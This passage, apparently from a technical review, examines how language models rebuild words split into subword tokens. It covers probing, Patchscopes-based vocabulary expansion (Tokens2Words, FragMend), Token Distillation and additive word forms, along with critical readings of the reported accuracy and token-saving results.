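Because the outcome depends so much on early layers, Busigin and Pinter tried to predict it from those layers. They subtracted the average hidden state of failed splits from that of successful ones, then scored new words by their position along the resulting direction. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures apply to clear successes and failures, because they left out the middle 60% of splits, and borderline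 cases would be harder. A probe like this could flag a badly split word before the model generates any text.

### Retrieval or composition?

Busigin and Pinter agree with Kaplan's team about the two steps but argue that the FFN composes the word from its fragments instead of looking it up. To test this, they multiplied the FFN output in layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4. Similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined. They conclude that the lack of any threshold or sudden jump rules out discrete retrieval.

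The experiment is less decisive than that, because it scaled the FFN's output and not its input. Even if the FFN had looked up a stored vector *v*, scaling would add *αv* to the residual stream, and the similarity between that sum and a fixed vector would change smoothly with *α*. The smooth curve does show that later layers don't treat the FFN output as an on-off switch. A test for look-up would have to vary the input, for example by gradually blending the attention signal of "po" into that of "err" and checking whether the FFN output jumps from one word to the other.

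Kaplan and colleagues suggest that FFNs enable the model to retrieve the word by refining the last token's vector. This refinement could be gradual, so their account doesn't need a discrete look-up. The key-value formula allows for this, because every neuron whose key partly matches the input can contribute to the output.

Either way, the weights must contain some knowledge of the particular word. Nothing about "po" or "or" suggests poverty, so no general rule for combining fragments could produce the meaning of "poor". It is still disputed whether this knowledge sits in a few neurons devoted to the word or is spread over many that also serve other words. Gurnee's group found overlapping neurons for compounds, which favors the second possibility.

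A general rule is more plausible for words like "prepared", whose parts have their own meanings. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested the simplest such rule, addition, in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*. They ran the two fragments of a word through a model separately, added the resulting vectors, and learned a rotation that aligned these sums with the vectors of whole words. They then checked, for 687 new words, whether the whole-word vector nearest to the aligned sum was the right one.

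In Gemma2 and Aya-expanse, addition worked well throughout the network, and in Falcon and Qwen2.5 it worked until the later layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well at the embeddings and then almost stopped working, which Peng and colleagues interpret as a sign of non-linear composition or memorization. In all six models, addition worked better for words with meaningful parts than for indivisible ones such as "limit". It also worked in the middle layers of the Llama models when they processed both fragments together, but this is weak evidence for addition because the second fragment's vector may already contain the assembled word by then.

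Both studies compare a split word with its single-token form, so they exclude names, technical terms and rare words that the tokenizer always splits. A store of words beyond the vocabulary would matter most for these words, and models may well handle them differently. A model rarely receives "poor" as "po" and "or" during training, but it always receives "unhappiness" as the same three tokens, so it may have learned to identify that word more directly. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method can't determine whether the same mechanism assembles such words.

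## Can the rebuilt words be added to a model's vocabulary without retraining it?

If a hidden state works as a word, one could store it in the model's embedding table. The model would then receive "unhappiness" as one token instead of three. Kaplan and colleagues developed a method that does this for both input and output. It doesn't change the model's existing weights, although the final version involves some training. Other groups have since found that the method reduces the number of tokens but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

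### Why fewer tokens matter

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, and a model normally needs a pass through all its layers for each token it writes. Long inputs also take a lot of computation, because the amount needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

English text takes the fewest tokens. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) compared 111 languages using the tokenizer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The same text took about 4.5 times as many tokens in Hindi as in English, 9 times as many in Burmese and nearly 10 times as many in Odia, a language of eastern India, though the number of characters hardly differed. A language's script predicted the gap better than the amount of text available in that language. Tokenizers learn mostly from text in the Latin alphabet, so they have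 few tokens for other scripts and sometimes have to split a single character into bytes.

Adding relatively few tokens can make a model much faster. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, gave Mistral-7B 1,000 new Arabic tokens and had it process Arabic web pages. The pages took 35% fewer tokens, and processing time fell by 42% on one type of chip and 50% on a newer one. The speedup on a given text would be the same whatever the quality of the new embeddings, even if they were random vectors, so it is useful only if the model still understands the text.

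### From hidden state to vocabulary entry

To add a word such as "unhappiness", Kaplan's team runs it through the model and uses Patchscopes to find the earliest layer, say layer 5, where the hidden state at the token "appiness" decodes to the whole word. If there is no such layer, they assume the word isn't in the model's inner lexicon and leave it out.

To correct the mismatch between hidden states and input embeddings, the team learns a map from one to the other, using words that already have an embedding. They run each token *t* of the original vocabulary through the model alone, record its layer-5 hidden state *h*(*t*), and look for the matrix *T* that brings these states closest to the tokens' embeddings *e*(*t*):

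minimize Σ ‖*T h*(*t*) − *e*(*t*)‖², subject to *T*ᵀ*T* = *I*

This is called an orthogonal Procrustes problem. The condition on the right means *T* can rotate or mirror the vectors but can't stretch them, so it preserves the distances between words. The team scales all vectors to a common length before fitting *T*. For a new word, they apply *T* to the scaled hidden state, then rescale the result to the typical length of an embedding. A second map, fitted to the unembedding table in the same way, produces the vector the model uses to output the word.

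The two results, *ê* and *û*, are still only approximate. The final version of the method corrects them with two further matrices:

*e* = *ê* + *W*ᴇ *ê*

*u* = *û* + *W*ᴜ *û*

The vector *e* goes into the embedding table and *u* into the unembedding table. "Unhappiness" is now a token that the model can take as input and produce as output.

### How "finetuning-free" is it?

Kaplan and colleagues call the method finetuning-free, which is accurate for the model's own weights because they stay frozen. But the method does train two matrices, *W*ᴇ and *W*ᴜ, so "without changing the model's weights" describes it better than "without training". All new words share these matrices, so each word doesn't need separate training. The main text gives the amount of training data as 20 million tokens, while a footnote gives 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 million. Either amount is tiny compared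 with a model's original training data.

The label fitted the first version, from October 2024, more closely. In that version, the team mapped hidden states to embeddings with ordinary linear regression, without *W*ᴇ or *W*ᴜ. They added 4,300 words from the test portion of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to Llama2-7B's vocabulary. Then they measured how often the model's most likely next token was correct, counting only tokens from the original vocabulary.

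| What the model received for each new word | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Its original fragments | 57.7% |
| Its hidden state, after the linear map | 56.7% |
| The embedding of its last fragment only | 54.5% |
| Its hidden state, without the map | 53.5% |

The map is necessary, since the raw hidden state did worse than the last fragment alone. Keeping only the last fragment lowered the score by just 3.2 percentage points, so this test isn't very sensitive to whether the model represents the new words' meanings. The mapped vectors recovered about two thirds of that loss.

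Writing the new words was harder. When the next word was one of the additions, the model ranked it first only 19.5% of the time, while the unmodified model ranked the word's opening fragment first 47.5% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a fragment like "un" is a correct guess for any word that starts with it, not just "unhappiness". The fragments also stayed in the vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the model often predicted a fragment instead of the whole word.

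They took some encouragement from a second measure, the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The new words scored 0.598, and the first fragments in the original model scored 0.556. But with 19.5% of words in first place, the highest possible score is 0.195 + 0.805 × 1/2, or about 0.598. The new words would have to come second almost every time they didn't come first. That is hard to believe, because the original model failed to predict the first fragment in more than half the cases. Either the 19.5% or the 0.598 is probably wrong, or they refer to different sets of examples.

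### What the final version saves

Kaplan's team reports that the final version improved performance on the added words with little or no loss of overall accuracy. They tested it, again with Llama2-7B, on English and Arabic Wikipedia articles and on PubMed, a collection of biomedical texts.

| Text | Words tried | Words added | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (English) | 14,100 | 10,100 | 10.5% |
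| PubMed (biomedical) | 9,500 | 5,400 | 13.5% |
| Wiki40B (Arabic) | 4,400 | 700 | 14.5% |

The team took the candidate words from the same test texts on which they measured the savings. This doesn't leak answers to the model, but it makes the savings look larger than they would be in practice, where one has to choose the words before seeing the text. The effect is probably strongest for WikiText-103, where a word qualified if it appeared once. PubMed words had to appear at least 5 times and Arabic words at least 50 times.

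Arabic showed the largest saving, with only 700 frequent words added. But Patchscopes could decode only 16% of the Arabic candidates, so the method misses most words in the kind of language that would benefit most from it. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that many Arabic words aren't in the model's inner lexicon, although a failed decoding is as ambiguous here as it was in English.

### Learning the embeddings instead

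Token Distillation avoids the decoding step. Instead of looking for the layer where a word appears, Dobler and colleagues search for an embedding that has the same effect on the rest of the text as the original fragments. They run a sentence through the model with the word in pieces, run it again with a single new token, and adjust that token's embedding *e* to minimize

the average of ‖*h*(new token) − *h*(fragments)‖²

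where each *h* is the hidden state of a later token in the sentence, normally at the last layer. Everything else in the model stays fixed. They use at most 25 short snippets per word in their main experiments, and one GPU can process 2,500 words in under ten minutes. They also got good results by matching hidden states in very early layers, as one would expect if models assemble words early.

Dobler and colleagues compared the method with Kaplan's on multiple-choice questions. The scores below are averages over eight models for biomedicine and four for French.

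| Embeddings for the new words | Biomedical | French |
|---|---|---|
| None (original fragments) | 66.5 | 73.2 |
| Token Distillation | 64.6 | 72.9 |
| Training on next-token prediction | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| Kaplan's method | 62.5 | 69.1 |
| Average of the fragments' embeddings | 60.8 | 61.5 |
| Random vectors | 57.5 | 52.7 |

Kaplan's method does better than the simple average, especially in French, but worse than both kinds of training. The comparison probably overstates its performance somewhat, because Dobler and colleagues added only the words that Patchscopes could decode, which were 60–90% of the biomedical words and 25–50% of the French ones. The rest stayed split into their original fragments, which the models handle well. Even so, Llama3-8B's French score fell from 69.4 to 62.6. The score of Qwen3-8B, a newer model with more multilingual training, rose slightly, from 81.7 to 82.2.

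Multiple-choice scores are also a weak measure of whether a new vector carries a word's meaning, since models with random vectors for thousands of medical terms lost only nine points. When Dobler and colleagues asked models to define the new terms instead, the models were correct 95.8% of the time with the original fragments, 74.4% with Token Distillation and 18.6% with averaged embeddings. Kaplan's method wasn't part of that comparison, but asking for definitions would test its mapped vectors much better than multiple-choice questions do.

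Token Distillation produces only input embeddings, so another method has to supply the output embeddings that the model uses to generate the new words. It works less well for short, ambiguous pieces such as "ed", and it can't help with words that the original model doesn't understand. But it doesn't require words to pass the Patchscopes test, which matters for languages like Arabic.

### Fourteen languages

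Mehta and colleagues tested Kaplan's method, which they call Tokens2Words, on fourteen languages, half of them in non-Latin scripts, using mainly Qwen3-30B-A3B. Kaplan and Reif helped with the code, but Mehta's team ran the experiments. The team then trained the new embeddings on text in each language, keeping the rest of the model fixed, so their results show how good the method is as a starting point for training, not how well it works without any.

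They first compared two ways of choosing which words to add. The usual approach continues byte-pair encoding on text in the new language, whereas Tokens2Words adds whole words that the model can decode. With the same number of additions, byte-pair encoding often saved more tokens but reduced accuracy far more, in the worst case by about 60 points on a topic-classification test in Odia. In the five heavily split languages they studied in detail, Tokens2Words gave a better trade-off between token savings and accuracy. This held even when they discarded the hidden states and gave the chosen words averaged embeddings.

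This may be because Patchscopes identifies words the model knows, or because byte-pair encoding adds fragments as well as whole words, and fragments are more ambiguous and harder to represent with one vector. Separating the two explanations would require adding frequent whole words regardless of whether the model can decode them.

Next, Mehta and colleagues kept the words fixed and compared ways to initialize their embeddings. Tokens2Words did best for most languages in non-Latin scripts, leading by around 20 points in several. For languages in the Latin alphabet, averaging the fragments' embeddings worked best, probably because Latin fragments are often meaningful pieces, while a fragment of an Odia word may be only part of a character. Tokens2Words also did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. Mehta and colleagues attribute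 this to weak hidden states, which is plausible because the method can only copy a word that the model has built properly.

The evidence that Tokens2Words helps models write in Hindi, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese is much weaker than the evidence that it helps them read these languages. Mehta and colleagues had the expanded models translate from English and scored the results by their overlap with a reference translation. In all four languages, averaged embeddings did as well as Tokens2Words or slightly better, and both scored below the original model. The group considers such scores unreliable for these languages, because a good translation may use different words from the reference. They also had GPT-5.5 judge the translations. Its ratings favored averaging in Odia and Burmese and Tokens2Words by a small margin in Hindi and Gujarati, but they agreed poorly with those of human experts in a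 Gujarati trial.

### Adding parts of words

Tokens2Words can add only whole words that occur in the text used to find candidates, which limits the savings where text is scarce. In a sample of 1,000 Burmese text sequences, only 193 words appeared at least five times, the minimum that Mehta and colleagues required. In low-resource languages, the model also failed to decode at least a third of the candidates.

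To raise the ceiling, Mehta and colleagues looked for smaller units. They applied Patchscopes at every token of a word, not just the last, and found that models often assemble parts of a word before the whole. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The hidden state at "ay" already decoded to "Lay" in the first layer, while the full name appeared at "la" only in the fifth. They call this subword detokenization and found it in several languages, including Gujarati. It fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that a word's middle tokens relay information to its last. But the evidence has the same weakness as Kaplan's experiment with whole words, since the vector may only list the fragments.

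The extended method, FragMend, adds these parts to the vocabulary along with whole words. A part can occur in many words, such as "the" in "they" and "either", and each word gives it a different hidden state. FragMend uses a vector from the full word if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the hidden state from the earliest layer where decoding succeeds.

New entries can also make tokenization worse, because common software applies them before the original tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits "development" into "deve", "lop" and "ment". Adding "elop" may change the split to "de", "v", "elop" and "ment", which is one token more. Mehta and colleagues therefore leave out parts shorter than three characters. This filter raised reading-comprehension scores by up to 15 points and hardly affected the savings.

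FragMend added two to three times as many entries as Tokens2Words and saved up to three times as many tokens in languages such as Burmese. Mehta and colleagues describe the cost in accuracy as small. That is fair for topic classification, where the Odia score fell from 82.3 with Tokens2Words to 78.5 with FragMend, and the Gujarati score barely changed. It is not fair for reading comprehension:

| Language | Original model | Tokens2Words | FragMend |
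|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| Gujarati | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
| Odia | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Burmese | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |

A model can often guess the topic of a sentence from a few familiar words, but it needs more detail to answer questions about a passage. On question answering, both methods lose information, and FragMend loses a lot in Odia and Burmese.

The gains in speed were modest. In translation, FragMend made the model 15% faster in Hindi, 13% in Odia and 8% in Burmese, partly because the models underused their new tokens. In Hindi, the model's output contained 12.4% fewer tokens than the original tokenizer would have needed, but the new vocabulary could have saved 37.6% on the same text. In Kaplan's first version, too, the model often started a word with its old fragment even though the whole word was available.

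### Building word forms by addition

A larger vocabulary takes up memory and slows down each prediction, so developers limit its size. Much of the space goes to forms of the same word. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, counted 24,600 English words in GPT-4's tokenizer and found that they come from only 14,300 base forms, such as "walk" for "walks", "Walk" and "walked". They proposed to store the base forms and build the rest by addition:

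*e*(walked) = *e*(walk) + *e*(past tense)

To get the past-tense vector, the researchers take every verb whose base and past forms are both in the vocabulary, subtract the base form's embedding from the past form's, and average the differences. They do the same with the unembedding table, which the model uses to produce output. Unlike Kaplan's earlier method, this doesn't require running a new word through the model to find its hidden state.

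The team checked the sums with Patchscopes in Llama-3-8B. When the target word had its own token, the model read 71% of past-tense sums and 92% of plural nouns correctly, directly from the sum. For words outside the vocabulary, these rates were only 9% and 30%, though processing in the early layers raised them to 29% and 56%. Capitalization worked well in both cases. Words with a new meaning or part of speech, such as "walkable", almost always failed outside the vocabulary. This suggests that addition can replace many existing entries but is a weak way to create new ones. Reif and colleagues kept the original tokens for the words that failed.

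They then trained the shared vectors on about 5 million tokens, with the rest of the model frozen. This let them remove about 10,000 tokens from Llama-3-8B's vocabulary, and its average score on nine English benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1. On one of the nine, a test of factual knowledge called TriviaQA, the score fell from 66.5 to 58.2. Reif and colleagues suspect that the model still distinguishes "walk" from "walked" in its last layers, where it now has to predict the base form and the change separately.

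In the published version, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) report freeing 10–40% of vocabulary slots across five languages, with minimal effect on performance, by training small modules added around a frozen model. They also used the approach in pretraining, where a model can learn to work with shared word parts from the start instead of adapting to them later.
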